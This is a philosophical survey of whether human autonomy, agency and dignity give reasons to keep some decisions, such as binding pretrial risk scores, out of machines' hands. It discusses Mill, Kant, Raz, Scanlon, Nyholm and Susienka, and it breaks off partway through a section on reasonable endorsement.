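# Human autonomy, agency and dignity as reasons to limit machine decision-making

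## The terms of the debate and how it began

Many philosophers hold that people should keep certain decisions for themselves, even where a machine would decide as well or better. They appeal to human autonomy (roughly, governing one's own life), agency (being able to choose and act) and dignity (the standing of a person as more than a thing). The same ideas appear in official documents. The AI ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 list respect for autonomy first among their four principles, and the Montreal Declaration of 2017, a statement on responsible AI, lists it second. The philosopher Carina Prunkl's *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* observes that such guidelines agree on protecting autonomy but differ a good deal on what threatens it. Part of the difficulty is that engineers also use the words "autonomy"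 and "agency", but with different meanings.

### A court with a scoring system

Suppose a court buys a computer system that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a crime if released before trial. The system bases this score on facts such as his age, past convictions and present charge. For the first year, the judge reads the score along with the case file, hears both lawyers and rules, sometimes against the score. Then the court makes the score binding. Defendants who score above a fixed number go to jail until trial, and those below it go home. A clerk prints the order, and nobody with the power to change it reads the file.

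In its first year the court has decision support, meaning that a machine's output informs a person who still decides. After the change it has machine decision, meaning that the output settles the outcome and no human judgement could realistically change it. If the new rules required the judge to sign every order, but she had only ninety seconds per case and was reprimanded for each departure from the score, the court would still have machine decision, because her power to decide would be only formal.

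The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, drew a similar line between computers that serve as tools for consultation and computers that act as "full-fledged decision makers". One of his examples was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections when physicians consulted it and could explain how it had reached its conclusions. Moor also separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people have the ability to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. The change of rules left the court's system with the same ability but gave it the final say, the power to settle a particular decision whatever others advise. The court delegated that power and may or may not have kept a way to take it back.

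The law article *Can Should Computers Replace Judges* considers a computer that makes the same decision every time it receives the same facts. It excludes programs that imitate a judge's discretion with random numbers or simulate human lapses of memory. The scoring system is also consistent, since it gives two defendants with identical records identical scores. Any objection to letting it decide cases therefore can't be that its decisions vary with mood.

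Machine decision-making may affect the agency of three parties. In a court case, these are the decider (the judge, who would otherwise decide), the decision subject (the defendant, whom the decision concerns) and the public (the citizens in whose name the court rules). One party can lose agency without the others losing any. When the judge loses the final say, for instance, the defendant does not, because he never had it. If the new arrangement wrongs him, it must do so in some other way. One person can also fill two of the roles, as when a patient lets a program choose her treatment.

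### Autonomy and its two parts

*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes autonomy as, at root, self-government. Prunkl, drawing on earlier philosophers, defines it more exactly as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. She divides it into two requirements, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that the beliefs and values be the person's own and not the product of manipulation. Agency requires that the person be able to make choices and carry them out, which takes both certain freedoms and worthwhile options.

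Two cases from Rubel and colleagues show how agency and authenticity can each be undermined. In the first, an employer tells an employee to work unpaid hours or lose her job. She knows what she wants, but he has restricted her agency by taking away the option she would have chosen. In the second, an employer lies to his employee, saying that the company will fail unless she works extra hours. She sincerely wants to save the company, but her decision lacks authenticity because it rests on a false belief that he gave her. Machines can do both kinds of harm. Prunkl mentions automated loan decisions, which can remove options that matter to an applicant's life, and recommendation algorithms, which can keep users on a platform longer than they would approve of on reflection.

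Authenticity is the harder requirement to define, since everyone gets their values from somewhere. Rubel and colleagues describe a test from the philosopher John Christman, in which a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection, including reflection on how she came to hold it. She is alienated from a value, in his sense, if she cannot fit it into an acceptable story of her own life. The philosopher Marina Oshana objects that this kind of test considers only the person's state of mind. Someone whose family and community expect her to obey her husband may come to embrace that expectation, so Oshana would also consider her circumstances.

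The word "autonomy" can also refer to a capacity, the successful exercise of that capacity, an ideal of character, or a right. Rubel and colleagues take this list from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A hostage keeps the capacity to govern herself but cannot exercise it until she is free. The right is a claim on other people to recognise her as able to govern herself and to leave certain decisions to her. Someone who says that a machine threatens autonomy might therefore be making any of three charges, each of which calls for different evidence: that people who rely on the machine will lose the ability to decide, that it prevents them from using an ability they still have, or that its use violates their right.

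### Agents and "autonomous" machines

Philosophers usually reserve the word "agent" for someone who acts for reasons, can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and is accountable to others for what she does. Computer scientists use the word much more broadly, for any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards some goal.

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton try to put both on one map. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions:

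- representing the environment and one's own state;
- having goals and directing resources at them;
- attaching expected values to possible actions;
- selecting and starting an action on that basis;
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions;
- learning from the gap between what one expected and what happened;
- autonomy, which for them means exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

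The larva of a sponge scores low on most of the seven basic capacities. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts up when dust gathers scores similarly low. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call both of them agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind. A grain of sand that drifts along the same path as the larva is not an agent. Chai and Railton treat self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms, which philosophers' more demanding sense of agency requires, as further capacities beyond the basic seven.

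"Autonomy" in the seventh dimension means less than self-government. Prunkl argues that the engineers' term resembles the philosophers' only on the surface. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without a human operator, or sometimes when it learns from experience. Neither use implies that the system forms values or is conscious, both of which philosophers normally consider basic to human autonomy. Human autonomy also underlies many moral and political institutions, at least in the West, whereas a system's autonomy is valuable only so far as it helps with the system's task. Prunkl claims that calling today's systems autonomous is no evidence that they have autonomy in the full sense, but does not claim that machines could never acquire it.

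The court's scoring system is a good test of these distinctions because it hardly counts as an agent even in the thin sense. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually call a system an agent if all it does is predict and categorise. The scoring system only predicts, and the court's rules set what follows from the prediction. A formula on paper could determine what happens to defendants in the same way if the court bound itself to follow it. Machine decision depends on how people arrange an institution, and it does not require a machine that is clever, conscious or capable of deciding anything in a richer sense.

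### Dignity

Two ideas of dignity recur in the debate. The older comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by something of equal worth, from things that have dignity, which nothing can replace. Persons have dignity, in his view, because they can set ends for themselves and bind themselves by a moral law of their own making. Kant called this capacity autonomy, and it is narrower than the modern notion of running one's life as one sees fit. From dignity he derived the rule that one must never treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means. The rule allows a judge to use her clerk as a means, provided that she also treats him as a person with purposes of his own. People do not lose their dignity by behaving badly, so even the guiltiest defendant has as much of it as the judge.

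In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from an older meaning of dignity, which was rank. Noblemen, bishops and magistrates had dignity, and other people owed each of them a certain treatment because of it. Waldron proposes that modern human dignity keeps the idea of high rank and extends it to everybody. He finds this idea in ordinary legal procedure, where courts let a defendant answer the case against him and treat him as someone with a view of his own to present, however weak his case.

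In both accounts, dignity is a person's standing as someone whom others may not treat merely as a thing or a means. Philosophers use the term "recognition respect" for giving that standing due weight when deciding how to treat someone. Dignity does not depend on being able to exercise autonomy. A patient under anaesthetic cannot act on her values, but the surgeons still owe her the treatment due to a person. An act can also offend someone's dignity without restricting his choices, as when a court official mocks a defendant.

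### Good in itself and good as a means

A thing is good in itself, or has intrinsic or non-instrumental value, if it is valuable apart from its results. Money is the usual example of something good only as a means. Many things are good in both ways. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon gives the examples of sight, health and knowledge, which people welcome for their own sake and for what they bring. Deciding might be good in both ways too. One can test this by asking whether anything is lost when a machine makes exactly the decision a person would have made.

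An objection to machine decision-making that rests on accuracy lasts only while the machine makes more mistakes than the person it would replace. Suppose a judge wrongly jails or wrongly releases nine defendants in a hundred, and a scoring system errs with twelve. A critic can object that the system makes more mistakes, but if the next version errs with five, the same reasoning favours the machine. A critic who holds that it is good in itself for one person to judge another, or that using the machine wrongs the defendant by ignoring his standing, could still object even if the machine made no errors. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has raised a related question about whether control over technology is valuable for its own sake.

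Most people whose objections would still apply to a better machine offer a pro tanto reason, one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. They then have to say how many wrongful jailings they would accept to keep a human judge. Some arguments from results also still apply when the machine improves. If years of relying on the system left judges unable to assess a case unaided, greater accuracy might speed the decline by giving them less reason to practise.

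### Wiener and Weizenbaum

In one of the modern debate's two early landmarks, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener attacked the belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and therefore stays open to human correction. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

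Wiener's main concern was speed. Even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may understand it only long after the machine has finished. To step in, they need both a way to stop it and information about when to do so. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he lacks information about his body's position. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His argument is about results, so a machine that reliably did what people wanted would satisfy it.

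Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was troubled that users took it to be intelligent. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as judging, even if computers could perform them. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes arrive at correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He held that the limits on their use are a matter of what people ought to do, and that neither technology nor mathematics can supply them. A few lines later he gives a more cautious reason: since nobody now has a way to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This second reason would no longer apply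 if someone found a way to make computers wise, but the first would, because it holds that the bases of their decisions are necessarily unacceptable.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote a hostile review of the book and took Weizenbaum to be saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence, but he argued that a computer would learn about the world through a different kind of experience from a human being's, and so would remain alien to certain human affairs. He confirmed that a main point of the book was that some tasks should not be given to computers. His example in the reply was psychotherapy, where McCarthy could see no objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy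 also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. He feared that a patient in the care of a machine would come to regard himself as a mere object, and that the image of humanity this encouraged would do too much harm to human culture. He had a similar fear about computers in general, writing in a line of the book that Berry quotes in an earlier article, *The Limits of Computation*, that they had amplified pressures already driving people towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of themselves.

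His objection to the therapy machine mixes two claims. The first, which resembles Kant's, is that nobody should treat a person as less than a whole person. The second is a prediction about how such treatment affects the way people see themselves, which evidence could in principle support or refute.

Moor replied to the book three years later, arguing that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone inside it, and a computer that has never had an infection may still be very good at choosing drugs for one. Moor thought it at least conceivable that a computer would one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice, and that whether one ever did was a matter for observation. This addresses the charge that a machine must judge on unacceptable grounds, but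 not Weizenbaum's concern about the therapy patient, since even a competent machine might teach him to think of himself as an object.

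## The view that deciding for oneself is good in itself

Weizenbaum worried about a patient in a machine's care. Defenders of an older line of argument claim that a person loses something when a machine settles a question she could have settled herself, even if the machine reaches the same answer. The claim is most plausible when the decision is about her own life, such as which career, home or medical treatment to choose.

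### Using one's own judgement

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be "a considerable loss" to replace even the men and women of his own day with them, though he considered those people starved specimens of what human nature could become. He did not suggest in the passage that the automatons would do the work badly.

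The example is part of Mill's argument against following custom blindly. He says that perception, judgement and moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that someone who does a thing because it is customary makes no choice. A person who chooses her own plan of life needs observation to see, reasoning to foresee, discrimination to decide and firmness to keep to her decision, while a person who lets the world choose for him needs only an ape-like ability to imitate. Mill grants that the second person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

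Mill defends choosing for oneself partly by its results. He says that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, which is an early version of the worry about deskilling. But he also calls the free development of individuality one of the "leading essentials of well-being" and complains that people rarely see any intrinsic worth in spontaneity. He treated choosing as a part of well-being, just as friendship is part of a happy life as well as a cause of one, because as a utilitarian, who judged actions by the happiness they produce, he could hardly value it separately.

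Mill's automatons are an indirect precedent for machine decision-making, because he imagines them replacing people altogether. If machines tried court cases while the former judges spent their days painting or raising children, the judges might exercise their faculties as fully as before. Mill's argument counts against a life in which other people or machines make most of a person's choices, but it is harder to use against the loss of any one kind of decision.

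Kant's argument is stricter, and it concerns autonomy only in his moral sense. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he wanted the will to find its own guiding principles instead of taking them from political leaders, pastors or society. He called the opposite, obedience to a law imposed from outside, heteronomy. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he mocks people who find it comfortable to let a book understand for them, a pastor be their conscience and a doctor judge their diet, so that they need not think as long as they can pay.

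Kant also thought that two people could do the same right act and deserve different credit for it. In the *Groundwork*, a shopkeeper charges even an inexperienced child the fair price, but only because honesty is good for business. His act is correct but has no moral worth, since he did not do it because it was right. Someone who keeps her promises only because a faultless moral adviser tells her to may be in a similar position, unless she understands the adviser's reasons and accepts them as her own. The argument does little to show that people should choose their own holidays or furniture, since Kant counted acting on one's tastes as heteronomy rather than autonomy.

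### Being the author of a life

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz extended the idea of self-government from moral principles to the whole course of a life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) explains that Raz judges such a life not only by what it contains but also by what it might have been and how it became what it is. Two people could therefore have the same job, marriage and friends while only one of them led an autonomous life.

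Raz distinguishes living an autonomous life from having the capacity for one. The capacity requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He thinks the capacity is valuable only because exercising it is valuable, whereas philosophers who think of autonomy as a set of rights care mainly that people had the chance to choose. Raz describes two invented characters who he thinks lack autonomy because their range of options is inadequate. The Man in the Pit can make only trivial choices, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except staying alive. A program that chose someone's career, friends and home but let her pick her lunch would leave her in the same position as the Man in the Pit, though more comfortable.

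Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people exercise it in pursuit of the good, so a person who is unable to be cruel to animals loses nothing that matters. By the same reasoning, a machine that blocked only morally bad choices would take nothing of value from the decider. A later study, *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, argues that this is too strong and that bad options can matter too.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, or things people are able to do and be, that belong to a good and dignified life. One is control over one's environment. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, notes that by this Nussbaum means the right to take part in politics, to work and to own property, and that she treats it as good in itself. If computer systems assign a woman her flat, working hours and benefits, and she cannot influence any of these decisions, she lacks this capability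 even if every assignment is generous. Unlike Raz, Nussbaum gives having a capability priority over using it. Someone with plenty of food may choose to fast, and someone who is free to vote may stay at home, but both still have the relevant capability.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. He expects most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, and the machine provides only the experience of it. He then adds a "result machine", which produces in the real world any result its user would have produced. This is much closer to machine decision-making, since nobody is deceived and the novel really exists. Nozick still found it disturbing, because such machines would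 be living people's lives for them.

Nozick's argument relies on readers sharing his reaction, but reactions to the experience machine change with how the case is described. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and asked whether they would leave it. About half preferred to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has. De Brigard did not ask about the result machine, which matters more here.

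### What people want from choosing

T. M. Scanlon's account is less lofty than Mill's or Raz's, and it makes it easier to say which choices a machine could take over without loss. His lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1988) and his article *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) both start from the observation that people often have good reason to want what happens to depend on how they respond when presented with the alternatives. He describes three kinds of reason and allows that there may be others.

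Instrumental reasons concern getting what one wants. Scanlon orders his own food because he usually knows what he will enjoy. He admits that in a restaurant with an unfamiliar cuisine, he may eat better if a knowledgeable friend orders for him. A program with a record of every dish he has liked might choose better than either of them, which would give him an instrumental reason to let it order.

Representational reasons concern what a choice expresses. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although he grants that she would pick something she liked better. A program that had read her messages and searches might also choose better than he would. He wants the present to show that he remembers what she likes, is willing to spend time on it and has imagination, and a program's choice would show none of these. He feels the same about furnishing his apartment and writing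 his own lectures, and more strongly about his career and how to live.

Symbolic reasons concern a person's standing. When people normally make a certain choice for themselves, someone who is not allowed to make it appears less than competent. Teenagers feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, and a boy whose parents made him follow a styling program would probably feel the same, even if it dressed him better. If every teenager in his school used the program, however, following it would not be humiliating. The symbolic loss from machine decisions could therefore shrink as they become normal, whereas a present chosen by a program would still not show what the husband remembers.

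All three kinds of reason can also count against having a choice. Scanlon would rather not decide whether his friend or a stranger gets a job, because he does not want the outcome to look like a verdict on their merits or a test of his loyalty. He also discusses Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her children will live. Scanlon says it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen. A person can therefore have a reason to hand over a decision even to someone who would not make it better.

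Scanlon's account also applies to the judge whose court makes a risk score binding. In moral argument, he says, people start from a rough, shared sense of which choices matter. They think it very important to be able to choose their own clothes and companions, and much less important to be able to choose what others wear or eat. The judge's rulings affect the defendant's life far more than her own. She may lose interesting work and a chance to use her skill, but her own wish to decide is a weak reason for letting her rule on a man's liberty. A stronger case for human judges would have to depend on what the court owes the defendant or the public.

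### Control of machines as self-control

Most writers on AI since Wiener have wanted people to keep control of machines because losing it would be dangerous. Nyholm argues that control can also be good or bad for reasons other than safety, depending on who controls whom or what.

He begins with what control is. It can be more or less direct: a driver turns the wheel, while a passenger tells the chauffeur where to go. It can also be more or less robust, since a skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and a poor one does not. Finally, it has at least five dimensions:

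- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
- how well one understands it;
- whether one can monitor it;
- whether one can intervene, and how easily and precisely;
- whether one can change, update or stop it.

A person who fully has all five, across a wide range of circumstances, has as much control as anyone could. More often, several people each have a limited share of control.

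The next step is to separate control of oneself from control of others. Philosophers have often treated self-control as good in itself. Those who see virtue as an end, as the Stoics did, count self-control as part of it, and Waldron makes it an aspect of dignity. Kant wrote that self-control seems to belong to a person's inner worth, although he thought it good without qualification only in someone with a good will. Controlling another adult is bad in itself because it denies that the other person is one's moral equal, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm makes an exception for children and animals. He also thinks people can want too much control, as the phrase "control freak" suggests.

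Nyholm draws two conditional conclusions about AI from these premises. The first is that if controlling an AI system can count as a form of self-control, it may be good in itself. It could count as self-control when the system extends its user's agency, meaning that it pursues her goals and she acts through it. Nyholm supports this idea with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" thesis, according to which some tools become parts of a person's thinking. Groups can extend their agency too, so a military unit that keeps its AI weapons under control shows a kind of collective self-control. A person who loses control of a system that is pursuing her own goals resembles someone who drinks too much and then loses control of a car.

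The second conclusion is about robots that look and behave like people. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but complete control over a lifelike robot could still symbolise controlling a person. Leaving the robot uncontrolled would be unsafe, so he advises against building such robots without a strong reason. He prefers systems that extend human agency and don't look human.

Nyholm's first conclusion is weaker than it may sound. He mostly reports that philosophers value self-control and does not argue for its value at length. Self-control ordinarily means governing one's own impulses, and applying it to governing a machine requires the further idea of extended agency. The conclusion also allows machines to make many decisions. A court that understands its scoring system, monitors it and can switch it off has organisational self-control by Nyholm's standard, even if no judge considers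 any individual case. Since the court uses the system to jail people, it controls others as well as itself.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, wants people to keep more decisions for themselves. In *Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI*, a lecture he gave that May, Acemoglu (2024) called human agency "a fundamental value" and defined it as people's ability to make decisions that shape their lives. He saw two connected threats to it: a growing emphasis on analytical skills and college education above all other talents, and digital technologies that sideline people. In a later essay for Gulf Times, he contrasted two models for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In "AI as adviser", the agent recommends and a person decides, while in "autonomous AI" the agent decides on the person's behalf.

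Acemoglu prefers an AI adviser to an autonomous agent because deciding, even with a machine's help, affirms people's sense of agency and purpose, and because much of life is discovery rather than computing the best option. His other reasons are about consequences. Autonomous agents would make firms more likely to automate jobs and would make bargaining harsher. Few human buyers have the nerve to refuse every price but the lowest, but a firm could train an agent to do so every time, and two such agents might fail to reach deals that would have benefited both sides. A firm could also train its agent to compromise, so this objection applies only to some agents, not to machine decision-making in general. Even the sense of agency is a consequence of deciding, and Nozick's experience machine could produce the same feeling. The claim that agency is a fundamental value needs the kind of support that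 Mill and Raz tried to give.

### Holding the outcome fixed

One way to examine this view is to consider a case where the results are the same whoever decides. Marta, an accountant, is wondering whether to retrain as a nurse. Left alone, she would think about it for a month, talk to two nurses and decide to do it. A program that has always predicted her choices correctly works this out in a second and enrols her. She starts the course on the same day, and has the same career, as if she had made the decision. What, if anything, has she lost by not deciding for herself?

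Marta has lost nothing instrumental, because she gets exactly what she would have chosen. In Nyholm's terms, the outcome follows her values perfectly, though she had no chance to monitor or change the decision. The clearest loss is that she never weighed the reasons. Scanlon observes that when a person thinks of a past decision as her own, she thinks it depended on how she assessed the reasons at the time, so she can ask herself why she made it and whether she still finds those reasons sufficient. If a friend asks Marta why she became a nurse, she can say what her reasons would have been, but they affected the result only through a prediction.

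A critic could answer that Marta has lost only a month of worry, which is a drawback of deciding, as queueing is a drawback of shopping. This seems right for some choices but is less convincing for a career, because thinking about a choice can change the person who makes it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* reports Raz's view that people create some of their own reasons and values as they create their lives, but finds his account of how this works unclear. If Marta's commitment to nursing would have come partly from choosing it, skipping the month leaves her on the course without that commitment, so the outcome is not the same. The program could make it the same only by producing the commitment in her itself, which would look a lot like manipulation, and manipulation threatens her authenticity.

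This makes the test hard to apply cleanly to the decisions that matter most. For small decisions, such as which train to catch, the outcome can be the same, but the loss is hard to see.

The result also depends on what Marta does with the prediction. If the program only tells her its prediction and she then spends a month deciding that it was right, she has exercised her judgement, and nothing that Mill's or Raz's account requires is missing. If she accepts every prediction without thinking, she keeps the final say but uses few of the faculties that Mill cared about. Some philosophers would add that if she had knowingly asked the program to choose, the delegation would itself have been an autonomous choice.

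Even a successful test shows only that something is missing, not how much it matters. If the program had found Marta a career she would like better than nursing, someone would have to weigh her enjoyment against the value of choosing for herself, and neither Mill nor Raz says how much each should count. Economists have run experiments on whether people will pay to make a decision themselves, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people's choices about AI agents partly reflect the value they place on taking part.

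### Objections

Perhaps Mill and the others value learning or achievement, and value deciding only as the usual way to get them. Mill's comparison with muscles suggests this reading. So does Nyholm's example of the gymnast Simone Biles, whose control of her body people admire for its own sake. Biles has achieved something very difficult, which most people don't do when they make decisions.

Cases with nothing to learn and no skill to display help to separate these goods. Suppose a dying woman is deciding which of her grandchildren should have her violin. She will never make this kind of decision again, and it takes no special ability. If a program gave the violin to the grandchild she was about to name, many people would still feel that it had taken something from her. The objector can reply that she lost a chance to express her love, which is different from deciding. Scanlon could accept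 this, since on his account choosing often matters because of what it expresses. The value would still not be instrumental, because a gift chosen by the program could not express her love in the same way, whoever received it. But only some decisions would have this value.

That concession helps with trivial choices, which are a problem for anyone who thinks every decision is valuable in itself. A thermostat makes thousands of small decisions that its owner could have made, and nobody regrets losing them. Scanlon can say that these decisions express nothing and don't affect anyone's standing. He also regards losing the choice not to wear a seat belt as trivial, although he acknowledges that others consider it significant. Raz can answer that autonomy is a feature of a whole life. He thinks an adequate range of options should include small choices as well as large ones, but no particular small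 choice is essential.

The difficulty with Raz's answer is that if no single small decision matters, a person can hand them over one at a time, with no noticeable loss each time, until she has shaped little of her own life. Mill's view suggests why this should worry her, since he held that people exercise their faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they determine for themselves, but it doesn't establish how many decisions are too many to hand over.

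The last objection is that the view recommends one ideal of life to everyone. A nun who has vowed obedience, or a man who is glad to let his parents choose his wife, may not want to direct their own lives. Mill was aware of such people. He attacked what he called the Calvinistic theory, which holds that human beings need no capacity except that of surrendering to God's will, and replied that a good creator would have given people faculties for them to use. Few of those he criticised would have thought this reply neutral between their ideal and his. Mill could reply that his ideal leaves the content of a life open, since he wanted different people to live differently, but it still ranks a life that someone has chosen above one she has merely accepted.

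Scanlon makes more allowance for differences between people. He says that the rough values people assign to choices are a starting point for judging principles and institutions, and that some individuals will not share them. He adds that being able to decide whether to have a choice is itself a good, and that people value it differently.

Nussbaum's emphasis on capability goes further towards answering the objection. If the good is being able to decide, the nun has it as long as she could leave, and nobody needs to tell her that her obedience makes her life worse. But this view provides weaker grounds for objecting to delegation. It gives us reason to condemn a court, employer or government that takes decisions away from people who want to make them, but not someone who gladly gives most of her decisions to a program and can take them back. Raz could still say that this person's life is less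 her own than it might have been, but he would have to defend the ideal of authorship that the nun rejects.

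## The view that machine decisions can wrong the people they are about

When a court makes a risk score binding, the judge loses the final say. The defendant never had it, so if the court wrongs him, the wrong must lie in how it treats him. Several philosophers think such treatment can wrong people, and some think it could do so even if the machine were always right.

### Someone to bear the weight

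The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends the stronger claim. She writes about high-stakes decisions between people whose roles already give them duties to each other, such as a doctor and her patient or a judge and a defendant. Doctors and judges usually have more time to think than a soldier under fire, so the need for speed is a poor excuse for handing their decisions to a machine. Her argument has four steps:

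1. Every person has a claim to recognition respect, simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, respecting him in this way requires that somebody bear its moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. An institution that hands such a decision to an AI system therefore denies the decision subject recognition respect and degrades his dignity, even if the system decides exactly as human experts would.

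The view starts from a distinction the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977 between recognition respect and appraisal respect, which is the esteem people earn by their character or achievements. A judge may have a very low opinion of a swindler and still owe him as much recognition respect as she owes anyone else in the courtroom.

In the second step, bearing the moral weight of a decision means endorsing it as one's own, for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for their life. A clerk who reads out a machine's output does not do this. Susienka distinguishes the problem from a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Suppose an insurer's system refuses to pay for a woman's life-saving treatment, and every specialist who later reviews the case agrees with the refusal, so there is no mistake for anyone to answer for. On Susienka's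 view, the insurer has still wronged her, because nobody faced what the refusal would do to her. Treating all patients the same way would not help, because nobody would have faced what the decisions would do to any of them.

As for the third step, Susienka accepts that many AI systems are agents in the computer scientists' thin sense, but denies that they can take on moral responsibility, because they have no self-consciousness or emotions and do not share human vulnerability. She draws on the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim that the force of an ethical judgement depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A judge who sentences a man to ten years has some idea of what can happen to a family in that time. Susienka adds that even if a machine could one day bear moral weight, it would still lack the judge's relationship with the defendant. This fallback is weaker, because the judge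 and the defendant were strangers until the court assigned the case, and the court could assign it to such a machine instead.

The second step needs more support than Susienka gives it. For Darwall, recognition respect concerns how people decide, not what they feel. Susienka goes further and says that making a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". But if a judge studies the file, listens to both lawyers and is untroubled by her decision, it is hard to see what she has denied the defendant. The argument is stronger if bearing the weight means understanding what is at stake and standing behind the decision, whatever one feels. A machine without self-consciousness would still fail this requirement.

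Susienka thinks that outsourcing decisions also degrades the people who would otherwise make them. When people stop making hard decisions, they let the capacities that a dignified life calls for decline, and they lose what the American philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility" for their society. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's remark that in a free society, every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence herself may come to think that the law is wrong, while a machine can apply the same law ten thousand times without doubting it. This part of the argument relies on predictions about how people change when they delegate, whereas any wrong to the defendant would occur the first time a machine decided a case.

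She argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. The philosopher John Tasioulas has also defended such a right, and some laws already grant it in a limited form. She wants public debate to settle which cases qualify, and expects them to concern liberty, health and relationships. She allows that her reason against machine decisions can be outweighed, and that a society might sometimes do better to use AI, for instance where the alternative is a long delay.

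### Judging people by statistics

Susienka also objects to how AI systems reach conclusions. A system might use her postcode or her parents' behaviour to judge her by people who resemble her in a few respects, but she thinks she deserves a judgement about her own case.

German constitutional law contains a similar idea, the "object formula", under which the state may not make a human being a mere object of its action. According to Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, the Federal Constitutional Court applied it in 1969 when it said that the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue people in their entire personality, as if taking an inventory of things. Orwat thinks that sorting people by algorithm raises a related problem, because it applies information about a group to an individual, much as a stereotype does. An airline that retires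 pilots at a fixed age, for example, uses age as a cheap substitute for testing whether each pilot can still fly. The data behind a person's score often come entirely from other people.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, consider this worry misguided. They argue that nobody can avoid generalising, and that a decision-maker who generalises can still treat people as individuals, provided that the information used captures the morally important facts about each person in enough detail. Susienka's claim that probabilities give no information about an individual case is too strong. A patient learns something useful when her doctor says that nine in ten people with her condition recover. A human judge who expects a defendant to flee is also generalising from what earlier defendants did.

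Defendants can still reasonably demand that a court look at enough facts and let them explain why they differ from others with the same score. But a better system combined with a hearing might satisfy that demand, so it does not require a human to make the decision.

### What a defendant could reasonably accept

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, focus more on the terms on which a system judges people than on who decides. They propose a "Reasonable Endorsement Test", under which an action is permissible only if it would be allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse.

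They derive the test from several moral theories that they think support the same conclusion. One is Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, which the philosopher Derek Parfit interpreted as a ban on treating people in ways they could not rationally consent to. Another is Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Without the word "reasonably", every convict could veto his own punishment. A reasonable person accepts fair terms of cooperation as long as others do too, so a burglar may hate prison but cannot reasonably reject all punishment of burglary.

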